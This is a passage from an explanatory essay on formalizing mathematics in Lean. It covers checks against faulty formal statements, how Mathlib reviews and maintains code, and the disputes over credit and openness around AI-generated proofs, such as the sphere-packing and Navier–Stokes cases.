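About 87% of the mistakes arose in translation, and the rest came from the source. Attempts to formalize a problem sometimes improve the original. For example, the informal version of Erdős Problem 978 gained missing conditions after several people tried to formalize it.

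Statements that only AI has checked, like those in Meta's ATLAS library, may be much worse. Bastounis and colleagues quote criticism of ATLAS from the Lean forum. Meta had reported that 56% of the target statements in one book were formalized, but Jack McCarthy looked at the book and could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the results proved in the algebraic geometry section were exactly those already in Mathlib. These comments cover at most two of the 26 books, but they are a good reason not to treat the reported 71% success rate as the share of faithful statements.

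Popular benchmarks for AI provers have similar problems. Ammanmanchi and Bhat, in *Faults in our Formal Benchmarks*, find defects such as missing conditions and wrong translations in every dataset they examined.

### Ways to catch a wrong statement

One safeguard is to settle the formal statement before anyone has a proof, so that whoever supplies the proof cannot change the statement to make it easier to prove. *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of formal statements of open problems, serves this purpose. After AI helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a formal proof confirmed the counterexample using the statement already in the collection. The same happened with the Hopf problem, which asks whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure.

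This would also help readers deal with proofs from strangers. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), a discussion on the Lean forum, Jason Rute notes that amateurs, some of them cranks, have started using Lean to show that their proofs are correct. A reader can check such a proof against an existing statement without first understanding the claimant's definitions.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem also uses the collection's statement, with changes only to things like imports and notation. It covers two of the four alternatives in the official description of the prize problem. But people can disagree about whether an official description captures the question they care about. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett reports that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a "controversial loophole". Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official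 description, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled the problem had been solved.

Another safeguard is to add test lemmas, which are simple facts that should hold if a definition is right. The *Formal Conjectures* collection once defined a polynomial with odd coefficients by requiring every coefficient to be odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its degree are all 0, which is even. So no polynomial met the definition, and any claim about all such polynomials was automatically true. A test lemma that 1 + x has odd coefficients would have exposed the mistake, because the lemma would have been impossible to prove. The collection now contains 2,144 test statements, and nearly all have proofs.

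AI provers can look for mistakes too. Google DeepMind regularly runs AlphaProof on the collection to try to prove or disprove its statements. Firsching and Lezeau, two of the people behind the project, say that a statement is probably faulty if it or its negation has a trivial proof. The paper reports that when people inspect AlphaProof's results, they mostly find faulty statements.

*Certifying Faithfulness in LLM Autoformalization* (2026) makes this kind of testing more systematic. Its method generates variations on the informal claim, predicts how each should relate logically to the original, and uses Lean to test whether the formal versions are related in the same way. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem should not imply that 0³ + 1³ ≠ 1³, but Buzzard's misstatement does. The method's weakness is that AI also translates the variations, so it can make the same mistake in them as in the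 original.

None of these tests replaces reading the statement and its definitions. Reading them takes much less skill than writing a proof, but the reader has to know both the subject and some Lean. It is easiest when every definition comes from Mathlib, because people have reviewed those definitions and proved many theorems with them. For terms Mathlib lacks, *Formal Conjectures* has 251 files of its own definitions and supporting results, which it gradually contributes to Mathlib.

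Even a correct Mathlib definition can mislead someone who assumes it means something else. Erdős Problem 274 asks about dividing a group into pieces that together cover it. The first formal version used Mathlib's `Partition` on subgroups, where the pieces only have to generate the group. The multiples of 2 and the multiples of 3 together generate all the integers, because 3 − 2 = 1, but neither set contains 1. Contributors fixed the statement by writing a new definition of an exact covering, which readers now have to check.

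## How Mathlib reviews, merges and maintains code

Review makes Mathlib's definitions easier to trust, but reviewers have little time to spare. *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) cites a roadmap from the Mathlib Initiative, an organization set up in 2025 to support the library. According to the roadmap, the review queue is the main limit on Mathlib's growth.

### One pull request from opening to merge

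On May 13, 2026, *The mathlib review queue*, the Lean Community's public list of pull requests ready for review, included one by Mitchell Horner that proves a version of the Erdős–Stone theorem. The theorem concerns graphs, or networks of points. In one special case, if every point in a very large graph is linked to slightly more than half of the others, the graph must contain three groups of points, each as large as you like, with every point in each group linked to every point in the other two.

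Contributors prepare a change in their own copy of Mathlib and then open a pull request. The Lean Community's *How to contribute to mathlib* advises them to split large contributions into small pieces. Horner's pull request adds 323 lines, builds on seven earlier ones and is the first of several planned steps toward the full theorem.

Mathlib's servers build the library with the change and run linters, programs that look for bad style and common mistakes. Baanen and colleagues count 26 linters in Mathlib that inspect each command as the author writes it, and 10 more in the libraries Mathlib depends on. Another 17 inspect the finished code. A bot adds a topic label, in this case `t-combinatorics`, and a script posts a comment listing renamed theorems and changes to the imports between files.

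A pull request joins the review queue only if it builds, does not conflict with newer changes and does not depend on an unmerged pull request. Horner's depended on seven others, so it had to wait until they were merged. Once a pull request is on the queue, anyone can comment on it. If someone asks for changes, the label `awaiting-author` takes it off the queue until the author has dealt with them. Three people besides Horner had commented by May 13, along with several bots.

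Next, one of Mathlib's official reviewers can recommend the change by adding the label `maintainer-merge`. Horner's pull request had this label and was assigned to Bhavik Mehta, a maintainer. By then it had spent 69 days in review.

Only a maintainer can give a pull request final approval. A program called bors then adds it to a merge queue and tests it with the latest version of Mathlib. Testing before the merge catches conflicts between pull requests that compile separately but not together, such as when one renames a lemma and another uses the old name. The main version therefore always compiles. If only small corrections remain, a maintainer can delegate the merge, trusting the author to make the corrections and start bors.

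### What reviewers look for

The kernel has already checked the proof, so reviewers mainly ask whether other people will be able to use the result. The earlier toy theorem `even_add_even` passes every mechanical test, but Mathlib would have no use for it. The library already has a version that looks roughly like this:

```lean
theorem Even.add {α : Type*} [AddCommSemigroup α] {m n : α}
    (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) : Even (m + n)
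```

The toy theorem covers only natural numbers. Here `α` can be any type with associative and commutative addition, so the theorem also applies to integers, polynomials and matrices. This is possible because Mathlib defines "`a` is even" to mean that `a = r + r` for some `r`, which doesn't use multiplication or the number 2. The name follows a convention that lets users guess what a theorem is called.

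Reviewers also look for unnecessary hypotheses. Lean Community explains that dropping an unneeded compactness assumption from a theorem helps even people who only work with compact spaces, because they no longer have to prove compactness each time they apply the theorem.

Reviewers also consider which steps of a proof should be lemmas in their own right. One pull request in the May queue proves that the AKS algorithm, a test for prime numbers, is correct. Its author keeps everything except the final theorem private because they think the intermediate results are needed only for that theorem. A reviewer who knows number theory may see other uses for them.

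A small change can also slow down the whole library. The tactic `simp` repeatedly simplifies a goal using all the lemmas marked for this purpose in Mathlib. Running it takes about 14% of Mathlib's build time, and one badly chosen `simp` lemma can affect thousands of proofs. Under the community's rules, even a very short pull request does not count as easy if it adds a `simp` lemma without a close precedent.

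Even after their code compiles, contributors often revise it before it is merged. Xie and colleagues' dataset includes 11,409 merged pull requests, and in at least 3,687 of them, about a third, the contributor revised a version that already compiled. Some may have done so without a reviewer asking.

Mathlib needs this scrutiny more than a separate project would, because all its fields share the same definitions. An awkward definition in a separate project mainly affects that project's authors, but in Mathlib, people in other fields will build on it, and changing it later means repairing their proofs.

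Baanen and colleagues add that review is a way to teach. Newcomers can propose changes without worrying about breaking other proofs, because Lean would report the error, and an experienced user then shows them how to improve their design.

### Who decides

Mathlib had 11 maintainers in 2019 and 25 by September 2022, when *mathlib organization* (Commelin, 2022) announced a reorganization. Until then, all maintainers shared responsibility for reviewing code, running the servers, moderating the forum, looking after the website and discussing funding, so the group could only appoint people it trusted with all of these tasks. The maintainers also had only one private channel for these subjects, so they discussed many things in private that could have been public.

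The reorganization created a separate reviewer role. Commelin compares maintainers to journal editors, and reviewers are a bit like referees. When a reviewer recommends a change, a maintainer is supposed to check only that it fits the library as a whole, without repeating the detailed review. Nine people had agreed to be reviewers by the end of that month. Separate teams took over the servers and the website, and contributors began to sort pull requests by subject.

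Anyone can nominate a new maintainer, but the current maintainers decide whom to invite. Maintainers serve two-year terms, which can normally be renewed as long as they stay active. They also appoint reviewers, choosing people who have submitted good code and given constructive reviews.

People who disagree about a change first discuss it with others who work in that area, then with the rest of the maintainers or on the public forum. The maintainers try to reach consensus. If they can't, the admin team decides on a procedure, such as a vote. The members of all the teams elect the admin team every year, with one vote each (Lean Community, *Admin team*). Contributors outside the teams have no vote, and neither do the companies that train AI systems on Mathlib. The first admin team had eight members, including Leonardo de Moura (Macbeth 2022, *New teams*).

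Mathlib had 28 maintainers and 49 reviewers in January 2025, according to Rothgang's talk *Scaling mathlib* (2025). The talk gives 53 reviewers by October, 26 of whom were maintainers, though a later slide gives 54 reviewers. Lean Community's *Mathlib maintainers* listed 28 maintainers in June 2026. Five worked for the Mathlib Initiative, three for the Lean FRO, two for the AI developers Google DeepMind and Harmonic, and the other 18 had academic jobs. There is no equally recent count of reviewers. Lean Community's *Mathlib reviewers* lists 44 people, but it omits two current maintainers and is probably out of date.

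The new role has taken some work off the maintainers. A maintainer makes the final decision on every merged pull request, but about a third now have a reviewer's formal approval first.

### Keeping merged code working

When maintainers accept code, they agree to maintain it indefinitely. Code that compiled last year may not compile now, because a new version of Lean comes out every month and Mathlib's own definitions keep changing.

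Renaming is one of the most common changes. If the maintainers renamed the toy theorem `even_add_even` to `IsEven.add`, they would leave this line in the library:

```lean
@[deprecated (since := "2026-12-01")] alias even_add_even := IsEven.add
```

After a rename, code that uses the old name still compiles, but the user gets a warning that gives the new one. The maintainers delete the old name after several months. They treat renamed files similarly.

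To prepare for each Lean release, the community keeps a separate branch of Mathlib that follows Lean's nightly versions. This spreads the repairs over the month and helps Lean's developers learn early when a change causes problems. If no good fix is ready in time, Mathlib can sometimes switch the old behavior back on while contributors adapt the code.

A proof that uses `simp` and then `rw` on the same goal can break when someone adds an unrelated `simp` lemma to Mathlib. The result of `simp` depends on which lemmas the library contains, but `rw` requires an exact pattern. One of Mathlib's linters warns authors about this combination.

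Build time also needs constant attention. A server measures every change to the main version, and a bot reports any measurement that rises or falls by 5% or more. The largest improvements have come from redesigning the library. Before Lean can apply a theorem about commutative groups to the integers, it has to search a hierarchy of structures to check that the integers form a commutative group. Mathlib used to define separate structures for combinations such as "ordered commutative monoid" and "linearly ordered commutative group", so five kinds of algebraic structure and four kinds of order could produce 20 combinations to search.

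Yuyang Zhao separated algebra from order, so a theorem now requires an algebraic structure, an order and a condition that the two are compatible. Lean searches for each separately and stops as soon as one search fails. This reduced search time by 20% and made Mathlib compile 6% faster. Anne Baanen made a similar change to how Mathlib handles functions that preserve structure, and the number of processor instructions needed for a build fell by 19%.

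Mathlib's move to Lean 4 left a great deal of technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later work harder. The people who moved the library were in a hurry, so when a passage did not translate cleanly, they used a workaround and left a "porting note" describing the problem. By summer 2023 there were over 5,000 such notes. Three maintainers worked through more than two thirds of them in early 2025, and about 1,500 remained that August. New features in Lean had made many of the workarounds unnecessary.

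A script counts the remaining notes every week and posts the result on the forum. Baanen and colleagues see a risk that people will focus on the kinds of debt the script measures, so the community keeps a separate list of problems that are harder to count, such as unwritten rules and badly organized folders.

Projects that depend on Mathlib have to keep up with these changes too. In 2025 Lean had no tool for automatically testing how a change would affect such projects. Lean FRO's 2026 roadmap includes further work on this kind of testing.

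### The arithmetic of the queue

GitHub, the site that hosts Mathlib, shows when someone last updated a pull request, but almost any activity, even a comment, resets that date. Commelin and Rothgang therefore built a dashboard that calculates the total time each pull request has waited for review.

Queueing theory has a simple formula for relating the length of a queue to the wait. If a queue is in a steady state, the average number of items in it (L) equals the arrival rate (λ) times the average wait (W). The roadmap that Xie and colleagues cite gives a backlog of roughly 300 pull requests and a median wait of about two weeks:

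```
L = λ × W
300 = λ × 14 days
λ ≈ 21 pull requests a day
```

For the queue to stay the same length, about 21 pull requests would also have to leave it each day by being merged, closed or sent back to their authors. That is roughly 150 a week, or five for each of the 28 maintainers if they shared the work equally without help from reviewers.

This is only a rough estimate because the formula requires the mean wait, and the roadmap gives the median. A few very slow reviews can make the mean much longer than the median. If the mean were three weeks, the arrival rate would be 14 a day. In May 2026, the queue included a 22-line addition about averages that had spent 77 days in review and a proof of Euler's pentagonal number theorem that had spent 112.

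Mathlib had closed 33,444 pull requests by April 5, 2026, which gives a rough check on the rate at which they arrive at the review queue. If nearly all of them date from after the large-scale move to Lean 4 began in late 2022, the average is about 27 a day. This should be higher than the arrival rate, because it includes experiments and abandoned drafts that never reached a reviewer, though a pull request can join the queue more than once if it goes back to its author.

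The Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap* set a target of responding within a week in 90% of review rounds by September 2026. With 21 pull requests arriving a day, an average wait of one week would mean a queue of about 150. Reviewers could reduce the queue to that size by handling 26 a day for a month. They could then return to 21 a day and keep the wait at one week, as long as the faster reviews did not attract more submissions.

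If arrivals stay above the number that reviewers handle, there is no steady state. As an illustration, suppose that 25 pull requests arrive each day, reviewers handle 21 and nobody gives up:

| Day | Pull requests waiting | Wait for a new arrival, if reviewers take the oldest first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 14 days |
| 100 | 700 | 33 days |
| 365 | 1,760 | 84 days |

The actual backlog has grown more slowly. The *Mathlib review and triage dashboard* showed 1,065 open pull requests on September 16, 2024, and there were about 1,500 in August 2025. On average, contributors opened about one more pull request each day than the community closed.

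Only a minority of open pull requests are waiting for a reviewer. In August 2024, Rothgang broke down a total of about 1,000 in *Number of open PRs*, a discussion started by Tan (2024). Around 200 were ready for review, 230 were waiting for their authors, 230 were unfinished and 150 depended on other pull requests. Kim Morrison, a maintainer, called the total "an embarrassing disaster", while the reviewer Yaël Dillies found it less embarrassing because the review queue was staying at around 200. That queue has since grown to about 300.

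Long waits also create extra work. While a pull request waits, other people change the code around it, and its author may have to resolve conflicts before anyone can review it. In *mathlib PR etiquette*, Ilin (December 2024) asked how to get two pull requests reviewed after a week without a response. Another user replied that review often takes weeks or months.

To prevent pull requests from being forgotten, the community now assigns reviewers automatically, based on their interests and how much work they can take on. Anyone else may still review. According to Rothgang, people are less likely to assume that someone else will review a pull request when it has a named reviewer. But some assigned reviews stall, and a person has to follow up on them.

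AI could make the imbalance worse. It helps contributors write code faster, but in Xie and colleagues' tests it was poor at recognizing code that was not ready to merge.

### Is strict review worth the wait?

Van Doorn, Ebner and Lewis observed in *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics* (2020) that expert users maintain most large mathematical libraries and spend significant time doing so. This is still true of Mathlib. Although some of its maintainers now have paid positions, most fit the work around teaching, supervision and administration.

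Reviewers get little conventional academic credit for reviewing. Someone who contributes a theorem can point to the merged code, but a reviewer's suggestions stay in a GitHub discussion that a hiring committee is unlikely to read. The 2019 paper on the library lists its author as "The mathlib Community", without individual names. A mathematician who needs a job therefore has more reason to submit new code than to review someone else's, which makes the queue longer. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians, recommends that universities change their incentives, that mathematicians give credit for participation in large projects, and that subject experts guide the maintenance of formal libraries.

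Supporters of strict review argue that bad code takes a lot of work to repair. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) argues that a lousy formalization of known results is worse than none. It describes a sphere-packing project whose team tried to clean up AI-generated code, found that this was more trouble than it was worth, and started again. Six of the paper's seven authors are Mathlib maintainers, so they know well how much work repairs take, but they also have a stake in the current system.

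The move to Lean 4 is evidence for both sides. Clearing up its workarounds has taken years, and many remain. But by accepting them, the community moved the whole library in ten months, and Mathlib users could benefit from Lean 4 right away. The move would have taken much longer if reviewers had insisted on fixing every problem first.

Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs is less integrated than Mathlib. New entries don't have to fit a single design, which makes it easier to add material but risks incompatible definitions. In 2025 the archive had 4.8 million lines, about two and a half times as many as Mathlib, although about half of its articles concern particular algorithms rather than general mathematics.

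A formula could also replace some human judgment. The blogger thequantummilkman, in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, imagines a score based on the length of the code, the lengths of individual proofs, the number of linter warnings and the compile time. Mathlib would merge only changes that improved the score. This could work for cleaning up existing code, but almost any new theorem would worsen the score by making the library longer. The formula also doesn't measure generality, which is a large part of what reviewers look for. The blogger expects the best-scoring code to look strange and the formula to need adjusting.

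Mathlib could also reserve strict review for the code that matters most. Reviewers have good reason to spend weeks on a definition that hundreds of later files will use. It is harder to justify the 74 days that the proof about the AKS algorithm had spent in review by May, since nobody else's work depends on its private lemmas. Even so, the maintainers would have to repair that proof whenever a new version of Lean broke it.

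## What AI companies take from the volunteer community and what they give back

AI companies rely on code that Mathlib's volunteers write, review and repair, and can use it without paying. The volunteers publish the code under the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it. People who redistribute it must include the license, keep the copyright notices and mark the files they have changed. Contributors also license any patents that cover their contributions, and they offer no warranty. Apache 2.0 doesn't require people who distribute software built on the code to publish their own source code, as some open-source licenses do.

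These conditions apply to redistribution, so a company that only trains a model on Mathlib may owe nothing, depending on how copyright law treats training. Mathematicians have mostly complained about the companies over credit, secrecy and unreadable proofs, which the license does little to regulate.

### What changes hands

Companies use the community's code as training data and as a base for new proofs. Google DeepMind credits Lean and Mathlib's contributors with making AlphaProof possible, and Anthropic's Fermat proof reuses files from earlier human projects.

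Companies also need experts to judge their results. Kevin Buzzard recounts on Xena that Anthropic asked him to look at its Fermat code. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten research questions whose answers they had not yet published, and invited AI developers to try them. Avigad (2026) reports in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* that Google DeepMind's system answered six correctly, and that experts called one of OpenAI's solutions "completely correct and also quite beautiful".

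Some experts now work for the companies, including the two Mathlib maintainers at Google DeepMind and Harmonic. Mathematicians well outside the Lean community are also joining AI companies. Coda Story reports that Jacob Tsimerman announced he was joining OpenAI a few hours after receiving a Fields Medal in July. Weinreich (2026), in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, describes the move as academic leave to work on AI safety, and adds that Tsimerman had already stopped taking graduate students because he could not guarantee them research careers.

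In return, the companies publish proofs and report bugs, such as those OpenAI helped find in Lean's kernel. They also share tools and computing time. Harmonic, for example, invited volunteers on a sphere-packing project to use its prover, Aristotle. Anthropic lent Buzzard the machine he needed to compile its Fermat proof, though the loan helped Anthropic at least as much as it helped him.

Companies donate to the organizations behind Lean and Mathlib, and some of their money reaches individual mathematicians. Weinreich reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google funded First Proof, a project to evaluate proofs written by the three companies' AI models. The project's directors received no pay, but the donations went toward research grants for the referees. Weinreich calls this arrangement absurd. Referees deserve to be paid for difficult work, but their judgments would be easier to trust if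 the companies they were judging did not fund their grants.

### The sphere-packing project

The best-documented dispute over formalization concerns Maryna Viazovska's 2016 theorem about packing equal spheres in eight dimensions. She proved that no packing is denser than the one with spheres centered on the points of the E₈ lattice, which fills π⁴/384, or about 25%, of the space.

Her proof uses a method that Cohn and Elkies published in 2003. Take a smooth, rapidly decreasing function f that is not zero everywhere. Suppose that f is never positive at a distance of 1 or more from the origin, and that its Fourier transform f̂ is never negative. Then every packing satisfies this inequality:

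```
density ≤ (f(0) / f̂(0)) × volume of a ball of radius 1/2
```

Each such function gives an upper bound on the density. Viazovska constructed one whose bound is exactly π⁴/384, the density of E₈, so no packing can be denser.

According to the Sphere Packing Project's own history, Viazovska began the effort to formalize this proof in February 2024 with Sidharth Hariharan, an undergraduate visiting her university, EPFL in Lausanne. She wrote the first blueprint, a detailed plan in ordinary mathematics that people could formalize piece by piece. Several other mathematicians joined, and in June 2025 the team opened the project to volunteers. Nobody seriously doubted the theorem. Avigad, Hariharan's PhD advisor, explains that the participants wanted to understand the results better and build libraries for future work.

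The team welcomed AI contributions. In fall 2025 the start-up Math Inc. told them that its system, Gauss, had filled 30 `sorry`s, including a version of a contour integral they had struggled with for months. Math Inc. submitted some of these proofs as pull requests and then stopped communicating. The team assumed it had lost interest.

On January 29, 2026, Math Inc.'s CEO, Jesse Han, emailed Hariharan to suggest coffee the next day. When they met, Han asked for help with the 24-dimensional case, which Viazovska and four colleagues had proved by similar methods. Hariharan suggested finishing dimension 8 first, and Han replied that Gauss had already finished it.

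The team checked that Gauss had not changed any definitions or used extra axioms, and looked for metaprograms that might have made Lean accept an invalid proof. During these checks, Gauss finished the 24-dimensional proof too. The team then agreed to a joint announcement.

*Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gauss took the project from about 20,000 lines of code to 80,000 in five days. A cleanup reduced this to 60,000 lines. The paper, which has a co-author at Math Inc., says the cleanup was harder than generating the proof. Dimension 24 took another two weeks. The code peaked at 500,000 lines, and Math Inc. used Gauss to cut it to about 200,000.

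Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) presents the work as a collaboration that began in November 2025. The company credits the team's blueprint and code and says the team had expected dimension 8 to take six more months, but it does not mention its own silence. It says that Gauss formalized dimension 24 "using only the original paper as input". But as Avigad points out, the 24-dimensional result builds on the 8-dimensional one, so Gauss benefited from the team's work.

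The project's own history calls the result extraordinary and describes the team's shock. Avigad is more critical, writing that Math Inc. "went dark" to get a splashy result and quoting Matt Ballard's phrase "drive-by proving". The project leaders worried that Math Inc. would present almost two years of work, much of it by early-career researchers, as a success for AI alone. They worried even more that it would declare the project finished, leaving nobody with a reason to improve the code. Math Inc. responded by sharing credit and promising to help with the revisions.

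The code needed a lot of revision. Gauss had introduced many small definitions with few supporting lemmas, and it repeated similar passages instead of turning them into reusable results. Some proofs ran to hundreds of lines, and others proved trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2 or special cases of theorems already in Mathlib.

By October the team had given up on the generated code. Avigad and colleagues write that Math Inc. had "tried to hijack" the project, and that the team found it better to throw the code away and write its own. None of the post's seven signatories maintains the sphere-packing project, though Avigad knows it well. They say that Gauss demonstrated what the technology could do but otherwise "contributed nothing to mathematics". This may be a little harsh, since Gauss also proved a more general result about modular forms that the team had hoped to include, though that result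 is of limited use in code that nobody wants to maintain.

The team still uses AI extensively in its new version, so it was not objecting to AI itself. Math Inc. could probably have avoided much of the conflict by telling the team in December what it was trying to do.

### Navier–Stokes and the question of credit

The formal proof for the Navier–Stokes equations was more clearly valuable because the result was new. Avigad and colleagues say there is little doubt that OpenAI's solution is correct, even though the written proof is mostly incomprehensible. The angriest disputes have been about where the ideas came from.

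Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combine an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions into one that blows up. Their method required an outside force that was not smooth, but the prize problem demands a smooth one. Around 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours to overcome this obstacle, and another model formalized the proof in 17 hours. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated the computing cost at several million dollars. Fefferman, who wrote the official problem description, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

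Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced related results. They proved blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, with help from several companies' models, including OpenAI's. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had pursued a direction it learned about from their work, and whether their private material in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had played a role.

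OpenAI acknowledged that a rumor about the pair had prompted its effort. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its statement that "no specific user data was accessed" and that its researchers and agents did not see the pair's work before publication. But OpenAI also wrote that it could not rule out a role for de-identified data from the pair's use of its products, though it considered this unlikely. De-identification protects a person's privacy, but it can leave their mathematical ideas in the data. Outsiders cannot check whether this happened, because the model is private.

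According to Scientific American, Bubeck said OpenAI had solved the Euler problem by totally different means, although its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's. The similarity is weak evidence of copying, since both groups built on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published work.

Buckmaster also alleged that Bubeck had pushed to remove Alpöge from authorship because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. In The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck says he never asked to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. He acknowledges saying it would be "simpler" if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic, but says they were discussing whether Buckmaster should lead a rewrite of OpenAI's proof.

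The competition also made the papers worse. Buckmaster and Alpöge had planned to spend longer on their write-up, but published early after word of their progress reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologized for one of their papers, which he called "AI slop".

### Reactions from mathematicians

The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) celebrates the result as a milestone but calls OpenAI's use of an inaccessible model a major problem for open science. On September 11, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields medalists, including himself, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argue that mathematicians solve problems to gain understanding, and that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could work against that goal. They also object that rushed announcements leave no time to isolate new methods or cite earlier work. By late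 September, the declaration had 8,000 signatures.

Henry Cohn tried for years to solve a problem that Viazovska eventually solved using his bound. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) considers her success a gain for everyone, himself included, because her solution opened up new work. He describes open problems as part of an exchange in which mathematicians suggest worthwhile questions and whoever solves one helps the others understand the solution. By this standard, a company that publishes an unreadable proof has used the mathematicians' question without giving much back.

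Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicts that the medalists' objections "will not age well". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he points out that mathematicians have accepted computer-assisted proofs and a classification of finite simple groups too long for any individual to absorb fully. He thinks a community may have to interpret AI proofs in the same way. The comparison has some merit, but the people who worked on the classification could explain their own parts. There may be nobody who understands any part of an AI-written proof, and outsiders cannot query a model that the company keeps private.

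OpenAI's release of 722 papers in October drew similar criticism on a larger scale. Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts, objects that the papers list "OpenAI" as their only author, and that people treated the problems as solved on the day of release. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), which opposes the automation of research, called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI (AHM 2026).

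DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call the release "industrial pollution". In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which people read, criticize, generalize and reuse it. DeMillo and Lipton now argue that a flood of papers will use up the attention this process needs. Lean can reduce the time people spend checking whether a theorem is true, but they still need time to understand it and decide whether it matters.

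Avigad and colleagues find "astonishing and important mathematics" in the October release, but also a remarkable disregard for readers. They praise two other results, writing that both contributed to understanding and that other mathematicians built on them. One is OpenAI's work on the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The other is Anthropic's work on the density of zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of primes.

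### The norms mathematicians have proposed

Mathematicians began writing rules before these disputes. In fall 2025, around 60 researchers and policymakers met at Leiden University, and on June 2, 2026, participants published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. The International Mathematical Union, the field's main global organization, endorses it. One of the declaration's values is that nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a proof. The declaration also criticizes companies for exploiting licenses written without AI in mind. Apache 2.0, which dates from 2004, is one such license.

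*Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026) reports that the declaration's main recommendations are to disclose the use of AI, send all papers through peer review, and use legal help and public funding to put universities on a more equal footing with companies. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven, complained to Sloman about secrecy. Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof's Olympiad results in 2024, but the methods didn't appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later.

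The University of Edinburgh notes that the declaration also calls for commercial AI developers to meet the standards of academic research. Its advice to policymakers, quoted by The Next Web, is "Don't believe the hype". Signing is voluntary. Weinreich, who wants mathematicians to reject AI entirely, thinks the text leaves signatories too much room for interpretation.

More detailed rules for companies came from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine mathematicians who announced their group on September 21. OpenAI said the same day, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that its new model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems and that it was discussing how to inform mathematicians. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, acknowledges that the group grew out of OpenAI's response to the medalists' declaration,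 which he had signed. But he says its members are unpaid and have accepted no limits on their public statements beyond ordinary confidentiality. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton gives the group legal, technical and communications support.

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians. A "clear plurality" supported the recommendations, which is weaker than a majority. The survey asked about one case, OpenAI's announcement of many results without details. The group first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models, then sets out what they should do if they continue.

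If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, AGMAI recommends the usual process of a preprint, peer review and talks. If nobody understands it yet, AGMAI recommends that the company improve the write-up, search the literature for ideas to cite, and formalize the proof where possible. The company should also help fund efforts to understand the result, but existing nonprofits should decide who gets the money. This would avoid the problem Weinreich sees in First Proof.

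### What has changed since

OpenAI says that it consulted AGMAI and drew on its recommendations for the October release, which came a week after they were published. Here is how the release compares with some of them:

| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | The results came from an internal model |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI used its own GitHub repository, but is exploring community-hosted alternatives |
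| Cite related ideas and write in the usual mathematical style | Avigad and colleagues call most of the write-ups "impenetrable"; OpenAI promises better citations and exposition |
| Formalize proofs where possible and include a challenge file for comparator | Fewer than half of the papers had Lean code; the repository includes a folder of comparator challenges |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | TechSpot reports that the model tried about 4,000 problems, with results in 372 groups |

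AHM accuses OpenAI of ignoring the "central premise" of AGMAI's advice. OpenAI did ignore AGMAI's opening request to stop using private models on advanced problems, but AGMAI wrote its other recommendations for companies that would keep using them. OpenAI made some changes in line with those recommendations, though the papers were still hard to read.

AGMAI has continued to put pressure on OpenAI. theHigherGeometer quotes its late October request that OpenAI release a result the company had shared with only a few scientists. OpenAI had said it was waiting for the Lean formalization. AGMAI wrote that now that the formalization was complete, there was "no scientific reason" for further delay.

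## Where AI-written proofs should be kept

AI can now write correct Lean much faster than people can review it. Mathlib grew by about 600,000 lines between August 2025 and October 2026, or roughly 1,400 a day. In February 2026 Tobias Osborne wrote on the Lean forum that he gets 2,000 lines on a good day from a single Claude subscription. He didn't feel qualified to judge their quality and thought it would be "indecent" to inflict them on Mathlib's reviewers, so he keeps them in his own repository.

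The discussion began when Buzzard (2026), in *sloplib*, asked what would go wrong if AI filled a separate library with correct but badly written Lean. ("Slop" is slang for low-quality AI output.) People have since proposed several places to keep such code and built some of them. These places differ mainly in who checks the code and how strictly.

### Mathlib's rules on AI-written code

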